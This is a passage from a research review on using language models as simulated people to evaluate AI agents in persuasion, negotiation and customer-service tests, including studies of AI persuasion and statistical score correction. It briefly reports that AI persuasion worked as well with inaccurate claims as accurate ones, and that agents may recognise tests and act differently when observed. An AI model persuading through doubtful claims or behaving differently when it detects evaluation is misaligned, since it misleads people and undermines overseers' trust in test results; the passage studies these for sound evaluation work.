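Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured the persuasion of human targets in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

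| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to replies of human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much opinions shifted, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

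Given that result, builders of simulated targets can check whether a language model playing a voter rejects claims that most people wouldn't recognize as false. If it does, the test will underrate an agent that persuades people with many doubtful claims.

In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. This experiment is the closest human counterpart to MakeMePay, although the request was honest and the sums were small. Nobody has shown how the amount a model gets from a simulated mark relates to the amount it would get from a person.

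The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A test that measures a simulated target's opinion only at the end of the chat would miss this decline, even if the target behaved exactly like a person until then.

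Hackenburg and colleagues used no simulated targets, so their results show how persuasive AI systems are with online volunteers but not how inaccurate a test on simulated targets would have been.

### One persuasion task with a program and with people

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct comparison. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models and the speed of their development. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of these things. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

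The researchers designed the game so that the target starts out preferring, say, proposal C, would prefer B if it knew everything, and would prefer A, the persuader's choice, if it learned only two particular facts. A persuader that reveals too much therefore fails. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in others it had to ask.

The persuaders were humans and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. Their target was first a program that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. GPT-4o sorted the persuader's messages into questions and disclosures, but the program made its decisions by a fixed rule and sent canned replies. People then replaced the program, some with assigned values and others with their own. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

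| Persuader | Program as target | People with assigned values | People with their own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, sees what the target knows and values | 65% | 66% | 94% |
| o3, has to ask | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Humans, see what the target knows and values | 22% | 35% | 54% |
| Humans, have to ask | 29% | 34% | 37% |

When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it succeeded almost exactly as often with the program as with people who had been assigned values. When o3 had to ask, its success rate was 45 percentage points lower with the program than with people, while human persuaders' rate was only 5 points lower. In that version of the game, humans beat o3 by 23 points when the target was the program. When the targets were people, o3 led by 17 points, although each figure comes from fewer than 50 games and the lead isn't statistically significant.

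People were easier to persuade partly because they were more helpful. The program answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, whereas a person might ask which option was best for the environment, revealing what they cared about. The program also kept its original choice whenever two proposals seemed equally good, while people could give the persuader the benefit of the doubt. Moore and colleagues applied the program's decision rule to the facts disclosed in the human games and found that o3 would have won 2% of the games where it had to ask, instead of 51%.

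Gullibility doesn't explain the difference, because people who were assigned values almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the one the program would have chosen, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. But these participants were unusually careful, because Moore and colleagues had excluded the games in which the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values, which were 182 of 413.

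Simulated people may not lower o3's score the way the program did. The program was designed to be stubborn and silent, whereas language models that play customers tend to volunteer information early and to be more agreeable than real customers. A language model playing a person in the same game might therefore make o3 look better than it is with people.

*Ψ-Bench* and Moore compared role-playing models with human targets, but the comparisons described earlier relied on a judge model's ratings. In Moore's study, prompts that described the structure of a person's beliefs didn't raise the ratings of plain language-model targets.

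No published study appears to have tested several persuading agents on the same task with both role-playing models and people, using the same measure, such as change in belief or payment, for both. Without such a study, nobody can tell whether a test such as MakeMePay gives agents scores that are too high or too low, or whether it ranks them correctly.

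## Why models make poor stand-ins, and what repairs have achieved

Pretraining ought to make a language model a reasonable stand-in for people. If 70% of people in some situation accept an offer, a model learning to predict text does best by giving acceptance a probability of 70%. Post-training instead rewards the answers raters prefer, so if they like acceptance slightly better, the model does best by accepting nearly every time.

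In the usual form of training on human ratings, the model earns more for highly rated answers and pays a penalty for drifting away from its pretrained version, much as some Diplomacy agents paid a penalty for straying from human play. Its best policy is to give answer a a probability proportional to

p(a) · e^(r(a)/λ)

where p(a) is the pretrained probability, r(a) is the rating and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If acceptance gets a rating one point higher than refusal, the model accepts 86% of the time with λ = 1 and 99.7% of the time with λ = 0.2. A small preference among raters can therefore remove nearly all the refusals.

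### Base models and their post-trained versions

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with post-trained versions of the same models. They used transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each model assigned a probability p to what a participant did next, and its score was the average of −ln(p), so a lower score means a better prediction.

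In the example above, a model that predicts acceptance with 70% probability scores 0.61, and one that predicts it with 99% probability scores 1.39. Both predict that acceptance is more likely, so both are right 70% of the time. If post-training only made models overconfident, it would raise this score without making their best guesses less accurate. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

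The base version predicted people better in almost every pair. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But for instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. All three families in the study are open models, and the gap may differ in the closed models that many test builders use.

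Post-training also changes how models write. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and post-trained models continue the same opening, and reports that post-training moves the text away from ordinary human writing. This may be why simulated customers are so polite and wordy. Rewording the prompt may not fully undo the change. Andric reports that Karouzos and others (2026) traced the loss of variety to particular stages of post-training and found it in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in the output format.

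### Questions on which people agree or disagree

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, had 45 models predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, risky choices and moral dilemmas. In simplified form, their score is

100 · (1 − distance between prediction and people / distance between an even split and people)

where the distance is half the sum of the gaps between the shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. Suppose a model predicts that everyone will accept an offer. If 95% of people accept, it scores 89. If 70% accept, it scores −50. The same overconfidence costs little when people agree and a great deal when they don't.

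Hu and colleagues found this pattern in 13 pairs of models. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain disappeared once human answers were about as mixed as a 75–25 split between two options, and on the most divisive questions the training lowered scores. They estimated that better instruction-following added 6.5 points on average, while the narrower spread of answers subtracted 1.7.

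Post-training helped overall in *SimBench*, at least for larger models, but it consistently hurt in the study by Binz and colleagues. The best post-trained model in *SimBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. Part of the reason may be that Hu and colleagues asked post-trained models to state percentages for the whole group, which worked much better than reading off the probabilities the models gave to each answer. A simulated person in a strategic test has to act as one individual rather than state percentages, so the narrowing from post-training probably does more harm there than in *SimBench*.

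Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget, and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation is poorly suited to these questions because people often answer them by rule of thumb.

### A counterexample and a conjecture

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, report that reasoning can make models more like people. In their game, one of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the 90% button. People were right about 61% of the time, and a perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time. Extended reasoning brought the best models to the human level. It also made them more like people on statistical measures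 of how they remember evidence and how decisively they act on it.

The models still lost points in different places. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with perfect play.

| Players | From choosing which buttons to press | From drawing the final conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Most of the models started out less skilled than people, so becoming more skilled also made them more similar to people. More skill wouldn't have that effect in the two-thirds guessing game, where several models already reason further than people do. Guiomar and colleagues' game also provides little evidence about bargaining, because no opponent reacts to the player.

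Teo conjectures that models repeat textbook solutions, while people compute within limits. A better model may therefore help if the current one can't find the textbook solution, but it won't help if the current one finds a solution that people miss.

But Teo presents no new data, and some of the earlier results he lists don't fit his argument. The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was further from that solution than people were.

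### Selfish and hostile roles

Training for helpfulness and safety might also make a model bad at playing people who are neither helpful nor safe. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 literary characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another model then listed the places where the performance didn't fit the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

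5 − 0.5 · D − 0.1 · M + 0.15 · T

where D is the sum of those ratings, M is the worst single one and T is the number of times the character spoke. A character who speaks four times and has one lapse with a rating of 3 scores 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

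Most of the decline came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, a drop of 0.43, or slightly less than one extra minor lapse per character. The drop was 0.65 for Qwen3 Max, 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same pattern appeared whether the prompt used "you are" or "you are playing" to introduce the character.

The result matters for strategic tests because many ordinary bargainers are mild egoists. A seller hides how low they would go, and a customer exaggerates a fault to get a refund. Yi and colleagues also found that models often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. An openly aggressive simulated swindler would be easier to spot than a real one, which would inflate the score of an agent being tested on resisting manipulation.

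But the study by Yi and colleagues doesn't establish that safety training is why models scored worse as villains, because it compared finished models that differ in many other ways. It also had no human actors for comparison, so villains may simply be harder to play, or the judging model may score them more strictly. *SimBench*, by Hu and colleagues, adds some support for the safety training explanation. Even the best models it tested often predicted people's answers to a Machiavellianism questionnaire less accurately than if they had assumed an even split. But the models did equally badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which safety training seems unlikely to explain.

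### Shared knowledge, shared models and missing stakes

Early simulations often had one model write every part. Suppose it writes both sides of the lamp sale, where the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60. The model reads both limits, so the buyer's first offer can reflect the seller's limit, which a real buyer wouldn't know, and the two may settle on $80 almost at once. Andric cites a 2024 paper by Zhou and others as evidence that simulations can look like real interactions on the surface while diverging from human behaviour.

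Most of the relevant tests no longer have one model write for every party. In *τ-bench* and in Andric's negotiations, each party reads only its own instructions. In the crisis game by Lamparth and colleagues, however, one model wrote for all six members of a team, which may partly explain why the members hardly disagreed.

Even with separate instructions, a tested agent and a simulated person that run on the same model may share habits that make coordination easier. The Diplomacy agents that did well with their own copies and badly with others show that this can happen. Whether it happens with language models in negotiation or customer service is largely conjecture, but a test builder could find out by pairing each agent with simulators that run on its own model and on others.

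| | Customer from model family A | Customer from model family B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from family A | 70% | 62% |
| Agent from family B | 60% | 64% |

Agent A does 8 points better with a customer from its own family, and agent B does 4 points better. These differences may partly reflect one customer being easier than the other. Averaging them cancels that effect and leaves a 6-point benefit from dealing with a customer of the same family.

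Seshadri and colleagues' results make up one row of such a table. Their GPT-4o agent succeeded less often when GPT-4o played the customer than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This result shows no sign of a large benefit from using the same model in both roles, although a single row can't rule one out.

Simulated people also have no money, time or reputation to lose. This may not matter much, since a model could learn to imitate buyers who were spending their own money. The customer-service studies can't show whether it does, because their human participants were also role-playing and had no real purchase at stake. A good test would have some people bargain for real money and others for pretend money, then check which group the model resembles more.

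### Richer persona prompts

The easiest repair is to give the model a better description of the person it plays. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings about how people differ from simulated customers. They instructed GPT-5 Mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks from *τ-bench*, with an agent running on GPT-5.2.

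| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Outcome calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
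| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and held back more information, as people do. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, and it showed less emotion than before, despite the instruction to show frustration. Its score for reacting to errors fell from 73.6 to 50.1, which accounts for most of the drop in the index. The agent's success rates with the simulated customer also moved further from its success rates with people.

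The size of that last change is uncertain. With its standard prompt, GPT-5 Mini had a calibration error of only 0.10 on all 165 tasks, so the 0.18 on these 50 probably includes a good deal of chance. Zhou and colleagues describe the experiment as small and don't conclude that prompting can never work. Still, the result agrees with what happened with the PPol personas, which made customers sound more human but made the agent's success rate less accurate.

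Personal details don't seem to help a model predict what a particular person will do, either. Binz and colleagues put participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results before the transcripts. The effect was close to zero for both base and post-trained models, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Such prompts might still improve the mix of answers across a group, which this experiment didn't measure.

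Changing a prompt can leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In Andric's negotiations, GPT-5.2 kept making counterproposals even though 15 of its runs covered 12 different levels of outside attention to the talks.

### Profiles drawn from real conversations

A persona that a test builder invents may not match any real person, so several methods extract profiles from real conversations. *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) infers a profile from a dialogue and then has a model recreate the user's side of it. RealUserSim, a 2026 method, has a model extract demographic details, sample messages and instructions on how to behave, then puts them in the simulator's prompt. In their comparison of methods, Kantharuban and Mueller built RealUserSim profiles from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

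These profiles come from real people, so they should cover more of the ways people differ. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay may behave differently when an airline refuses a refund. Sample messages are also risky because the models Gao and colleagues tested tended to copy whatever examples they were given.

A profile can also reveal how the original conversation ended. If a customer walked out because the agent was rude, the profile might describe them as someone who gives up easily. The simulated customer may then walk out on a polite agent too, so the test would miss the polite agent's better performance. *TRACER* (2026), which builds profiles from business dialogues, tries to prevent this by hiding the outcome and inferring the customer's personality and first request from the early part of the conversation.

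The best evidence on agents' scores comes from Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, which improved both realism and the accuracy of the agent's success rate. CUE converts a conversation into a set of numbers, then turns those numbers into instructions for the simulator. This also lets it generate new customers who resemble the real ones without copying any of them. The success rate is the measure that matters here, but the improvement was for a single agent.

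### Deliberately uncooperative simulators

If simulated people are too easy to deal with, a builder can tell some of them to be difficult, but it is hard to choose how many. Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of cooperative simulated customers, 40% of difficult ones and 64% of real people. A mixture with 40% difficult customers then gives the same score as real people, since 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64.

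That mixture may be wrong for another agent. If agent B succeeds with 70% of cooperative customers and 60% of difficult ones, its predicted score is 66%, ahead of A's. But if people are difficult in ways that the instructions left out, B might succeed with only 58% of real customers. The builder would have to test at least one more agent with people before trusting the ranking.

In the persuasion game by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, when o3 had to ask about the target's knowledge and values, it was far less persuasive with their silent program than with people. Difficult counterparts are useful for finding an agent's weaknesses, but making a simulator harder doesn't by itself bring scores closer to those with people.

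### Models trained on people's choices and messages

Another repair is to train a model further on human data. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on Psych-101, a large set of experiment transcripts. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people's responses better in experiments outside its training data, with an average gain of 0.28 standard deviations. That is about twice the average loss they found from post-training, so further training does not inevitably cause such a loss.

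Centaur did less well in other tests. In *SimBench*, it improved on its 70-billion-parameter base model but scored 8.5, against 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-following version. Hu and colleagues note that the two succeed on different questions, and that Centaur better preserves the spread of answers where people disagree. In the button game, Guiomar and colleagues found that Centaur models performed close to chance and no better than comparable Llama models.

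Centaur may do well in one kind of test and badly in another because predicting a person's next move is easier than playing a whole game. A model predicting from a transcript is given the person's actual earlier moves, while a model playing a game has to build on its own, so small errors can add up. Suppose a real bargainer has a 1% chance of accepting on each of 15 turns and the model has a 3% chance. The average of −ln(p) per turn differs by just 0.009, but 37% of the model's negotiations end in a deal, compared with 14% of the real ones.

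Teo cites a more encouraging result from Kolluri and others (2025), who trained a model on answers from earlier social-science experiments. Its answers matched the human distributions 36% better than the untuned model's did, and 15% better than GPT-4o's. This result, too, concerns answers to questions rather than play against an agent.

UserLM is trained to write the user's side of conversations instead of the assistant's. Naous and others (2025), who studied such models, found that better assistants don't make better simulated users, according to Zhou and colleagues. But the four specialised simulators in the *τ-bench* comparison had disappointing results.

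| Specialised simulator | User-Sim Index | Outcome calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| CoSER-8B | 67.2 | 0.109 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.140 |
| HumanLike-7B | 59.8 | 0.220 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.192 |

Only CoSER-8B had a smaller calibration error than the median general-purpose simulator, whose error was 0.123. UserLM-8B reacted to errors more like people than most general-purpose models did, but it used words of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. It also put nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes into each message.

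Small size might explain some of these results, since three of the four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it doesn't explain all of them. HumanLike-7B is a further-trained version of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 69.5 on the index with a calibration error of 0.125. The extra training seems to have made the model worse at playing a customer. However, none of the four was trained on conversations in which people did these customer-service tasks, and Zhou and colleagues suggest trying that with a separate set of such conversations.

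### Base models

Using a base model avoids whatever damage post-training does. Andric cites a 2025 paper by West and Potts in which base models were better than post-trained ones at choosing randomly and at playing strategies that mix several moves. Both abilities would help a simulated opponent in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

Running a whole negotiation with a base model is much harder. The model has to follow a private brief throughout, stay in character and reply in a format the test program can read. Andric expects base models to reproduce human variety better, but he left them out of his negotiations because they rarely keep to the required format. No result in this literature shows that using a base model as the counterpart brings an agent's score closer to its score with people.

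The *SimBench* results suggest a compromise. A test builder could ask a post-trained model what percentage of buyers would refuse an offer, then have a program draw at random to decide whether this buyer refuses. The model would then write only the buyer's reply. The program would have to draw once for each buyer and keep the result, because with a fresh draw for every offer, an agent could repeat a low offer until the buyer accepted it.

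### Hand-coded behavioural rules

A builder can go further and let a fixed rule make all the strategic decisions. The rule determines when the counterpart concedes or walks away, and a language model turns those decisions into sentences. The strategy is then easy to inspect, costs little to run and doesn't change when a provider updates its model.

Rules of this kind fixed the most obvious fault in Andric's negotiations, since programs that conceded more often as the deadline approached nearly always reached agreement. But Andric took the rules from negotiation research and didn't fit them to people playing this game, so the programs' agreement rate could be as far from the human rate as the language models' rate was. He also had the programs negotiate with one another, not with an agent being tested.

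Moore's simulated targets for persuasion tests come closer to a validated example. When the simulation included an explicit statistical model of the targets' beliefs, their changes of belief scored about as well as the human reference. But the program that made o3 look so unpersuasive was also a hand-coded rule. Whether a rule helps depends on whether someone has checked it against people doing the same task.

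### Mixed panels of models

The last repair is to run the test with several models and average the results. This adds some variety, as pooling different versions and settings of Qwen did in Teo's public goods game. It also protects against the quirks of one model, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a result is less likely to depend on a particular model or prompt when simulators agree.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that the models share. If model m gets weight w_m in the panel, the panel's error is

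Σ_m w_m · [V(a; m) − V(a; human)]

where V(a; m) is agent a's score with simulated people played by model m. If two models inflate the score by 6 and 10 points, an equal panel inflates it by 8. In Zhou and colleagues' study, most of the general-purpose simulators erred in the same direction, so a panel of them would still make the agent look too good.

The specialised simulators all gave the agent a lower score than people did, so adding them could bring the average down to the human figure. But they seem to lower the score by playing the customer badly, so including them would favour an agent that handles their confusion well, even if real customers are never confused in that way.

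A panel of models can also match people on average even if no single model in it resembles a person. In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, a different model came closest to people on each of the six parts of the User-Sim Index. Qwen3-235B, for example, had the most human style, and GPT-5.1 had the most human reactions to errors. Pooling them gives some simulated customers with a natural style and others with natural reactions, but an agent that serves the public has to deal with both in the same person. A builder can choose weights that make the panel's errors cancel only after measuring how at least some agents score with real people.

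## Choosing the human comparison and correcting the score

Before measuring how an agent scores with real people, a test builder has to decide which people to study. In the lamp example, asking $100 earns more than asking $80 if three quarters of buyers would pay $100, but less if only a quarter would. If three quarters of collectors would pay $100 but only a quarter of ordinary shoppers would, a test builder who studied ordinary shoppers would pick the wrong seller for a shop that serves collectors.

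### Which people, and what they have at stake

Experience can change behaviour greatly. In the two-player guessing game, audiences at economics and psychology conferences found the winning guess of 0 far more often than undergraduates. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters were much more persuasive than crowd workers. The human comparison for an agent that will bargain with professional buyers therefore needs to include professional buyers, even though crowd workers are cheaper and easier to find.

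Ordinary customers also differ from one another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who ran the customer-service test with 451 Americans, write that there is "no single kind of human user" and list differences in language, expertise, patience and willingness to correct a system. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent's success rate differed by 11 points between speakers of two American dialects.

Role-play can also change the result. In the persuasion game by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, some people played with their own values and others with assigned ones. o3 did much better with people using their own values than with role-players when it could see what its targets knew and valued, but somewhat worse when it had to ask. The two sets of games also differed in other ways, but the results give no reason to assume that role-players are always easier or always harder to persuade.

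Small payments are a partial remedy. Godazgar and colleagues paid their bargainers a bonus of up to £3.06, based on one round chosen at random from the ten they played. Any round could determine the bonus, so every round mattered, and a builder with a fixed budget can offer ten times as much per round by paying for one round instead of all ten. But £3 is still a poor substitute for the stakes of a salary negotiation or a company's annual contract with a supplier.

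### What people do when told they face a language model

The same person may also play differently when they believe the other players are language models. For *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited 72 university students, mostly from quantitative subjects other than economics. In April 2024, each student played a three-player guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The prize was £3 each time, and nobody saw results until the end.

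| | Playing with two students | Playing with ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share who guessed 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half the students guessed lower when they played with the models, by an average of 18 points. More than a third guessed higher, by an average of 7, and the rest didn't change their guesses.

The strongest players were more likely than others to choose 0. Barak and Costa-Gomes classed 12 students as having high strategic ability, because they had found the winning guess of 0 in a two-player game, responded correctly when told their opponents' numbers, and made guesses that fitted their own predictions. These students were a sixth of the sample but made over a third of the zero guesses against the models. (A direct comparison with the other students fell short of statistical significance, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the group had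 12 members or 17.)

Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models would reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. Both models guessed 50. If a student guessed g, the target was 2 × (100 + g)/9, and every guess from 0 to 49 was closer to it than 50 was. The students changed their play because of a mistaken belief about the models, but they still won.

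Some of the change may have come from practice, because every student played with people first. In one of the four sessions, the game with people was the first task of all. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The share guessing 0 still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this also falls just short of significance. An experiment in which half the students played with the models first would separate the effect of practice from that of beliefs about models. The models are also old, and people who have used newer ones may expect something different.

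### Whether people in deployment will know

If people play differently against AI, the people in the human comparison have to know as much about the AI's involvement as people will when the agent is in use. Suppose a large crowd guesses 29 on average when it doesn't know an AI is playing and 23 when it does. The winning numbers, two-thirds of each average, are then 19.3 and 15.3. An agent that guesses 19 therefore beats one that guesses 15 only when the crowd doesn't know.

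Disclosing that a bargaining agent is an AI can lower its earnings. Godazgar and colleagues found that players labelled as AI earned 18% less than players labelled as human. About 71% of the difference came from smaller payoffs in the deals that included them. The other 29% arose because they were part of the final deal less often, in 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2% for players labelled as human. There was little sign that the penalty shrank over ten rounds, or that it was smaller when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person.

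However, people aren't always harsher on AI. In Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated more with GPT-5.2 than with one another when they could chat. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) also describes mixed evidence on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person. A builder therefore can't run the human study without disclosure and then subtract a standard penalty.

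If a company will tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, the participants in its human study should know that too. If only a share d of customers will know, the score to estimate is

d · V(told) + (1 − d) · V(not told)

where V(told) and V(not told) are the agent's scores with people who know and people who don't. With scores of 0.60 and 0.72 and three quarters of customers in the know, the result is 0.63. Studying people who don't know usually requires some deception, which calls for ethical review and an explanation to participants afterwards. A builder can give the simulated person the same information, but only a comparison with people can establish whether it then changes its behaviour as they do.

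### Whether the tested agent notices the simulation

The tested agent may also work out that its counterpart isn't human. The clues can be obvious. When GPT-5 Mini played a customer, its messages were full of dashes, which people hardly ever typed. An agent that recognised a simulated customer might follow the rules more carefully than with a real one, or bargain harder because nobody could be hurt.

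The available evidence concerns recognising tests in general. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), even small mismatches between a test and real use can let a model recognise the test. The paper compared traditional handcrafted tests of GPT-5.2 with simulations of its deployment, using several measures of how often the model could tell, or mentioned, that it was in a test. All of these rates in the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, and they were generally much closer to them than the rates in the handcrafted tests were.

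No published experiment appears to show that an agent negotiates, persuades or serves customers differently because it has recognised a simulated person. A builder could test for this by running the same simulated customers twice, telling the agent once that the customer is a person and once that it is a language model. If the agent's success rate were 6 points higher when it was told the customer was a language model, and it normally recognised half of its simulated customers without being told, recognition would inflate its score by roughly 3 points.

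### Correcting the score with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that corrects many simulated results with a small number of human ones. It doesn't require the builder to know why the simulated people are wrong. Suppose the agent completes N scenarios with simulated people, with an average result of S_N. In n other scenarios, it meets both a simulated person and a real one, and scores sᵢ and hᵢ. The corrected score is

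S_N + (1/n) · Σᵢ (hᵢ − sᵢ)

On average, S_N equals V(a; simulated), the agent's score against the simulated population. The second term averages V(a; human) − V(a; simulated), so the sum averages V(a; human), the score the builder wants. This holds however unrealistic the simulated people are. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the general method, which also works for other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

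Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired scenarios, it succeeds with 76% of the simulated people and 62% of the real ones. The corrected score is 0.75 + (0.62 − 0.76) = 0.61.

The precision depends on how well the simulated results track the human ones from scenario to scenario. Let s_H and s_S be the standard deviations of the human and simulated results and ρ the correlation between them in the paired scenarios. The paired differences then have variance

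s_D² = s_H² + s_S² − 2ρ · s_H · s_S

and the corrected score has a standard error of

√(s_S²/N + s_D²/n)

When each result is either a success or a failure, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so s_H is about 0.49 and s_S is about 0.43. Suppose the correlation is 0.6. The agent then succeeds with both the simulated and the real person in about 60 of the 100 scenarios, fails with both in about 22, succeeds only with the simulated person in about 16, and only with the real one in about 2. The standard error is about 0.043.

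A weight on the correction can make it more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes this form of the method, which can be written as

h_n + λ · (S_N − s_n)

where h_n and s_n are the average human and simulated results in the paired scenarios. With λ = 1, this is the corrected score above, and with λ = 0, it is the human average alone. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The most precise choice is λ = ρ · (s_H/s_S) · N/(N + n), which is about 0.62 here.

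| Estimate | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated runs, uncorrected | 0.75 | 0.014 |
| 100 human runs alone | 0.62 | 0.049 |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.043 |
| Correction with the best λ | 0.61 | 0.040 |

The uncorrected score has by far the smallest standard error, but its 95% confidence interval, from 0.72 to 0.78, is far from every estimate that uses people. The weight also protects against a poor simulator. With these success rates, if the correlation were below about 0.49, the correction with λ = 1 would be less precise than the human runs alone. The best weight never gives a less precise estimate than the human runs alone, because it shrinks towards zero as the correlation does. The builder has to estimate the weight from the data, so these guarantees are approximate in small samples.

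### Why the saving is modest, and when it grows

With the best weight, the corrected score is as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

human runs. In the example, the 100 human runs become worth about 149. More simulated runs add little, because the number can't exceed n/(1 − ρ²), or 156.

| Correlation | Worth of 100 human runs with 1,000 simulated runs | With unlimited simulated runs |
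|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 117 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 149 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 239 | 278 |

So far, the gains in practice have been at the lower end. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above. In two large social surveys, with 100 human responses as the reference, the gain was at most 14%.

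Part of the explanation is that models predict people poorly, but Hullman and colleagues point out that people are also hard to predict. The same person may answer the same question differently on another day, and no simulator can anticipate that.

Chance has a similar effect in conversations. By a rough estimate, GPT-4o's true success rates across the shop tasks in *τ-bench* follow a beta distribution with a = 0.86 and b = 0.54. Under that distribution, two independent runs of the same task have a correlation of 1/(a + b + 1), or about 0.42. Even if a simulator gave the agent exactly the right success rate on every task, one simulated run per task would correlate with one human run at only about 0.42, because a single success or failure is a noisy measure of a task's difficulty. Averaging eight simulated runs of each task would raise the correlation with a single human run to about 0.60,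 and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to about 0.65.

Inflation also limits the correlation when results are pass or fail. If an agent succeeds with 76% of simulated people and 62% of real ones, some results must disagree, and the correlation can't exceed about 0.72. The correlation can be higher when the score is an amount of money. For example, if a simulator makes every deal exactly $10 too favourable, its scores still have a correlation of 1 with those from real people.

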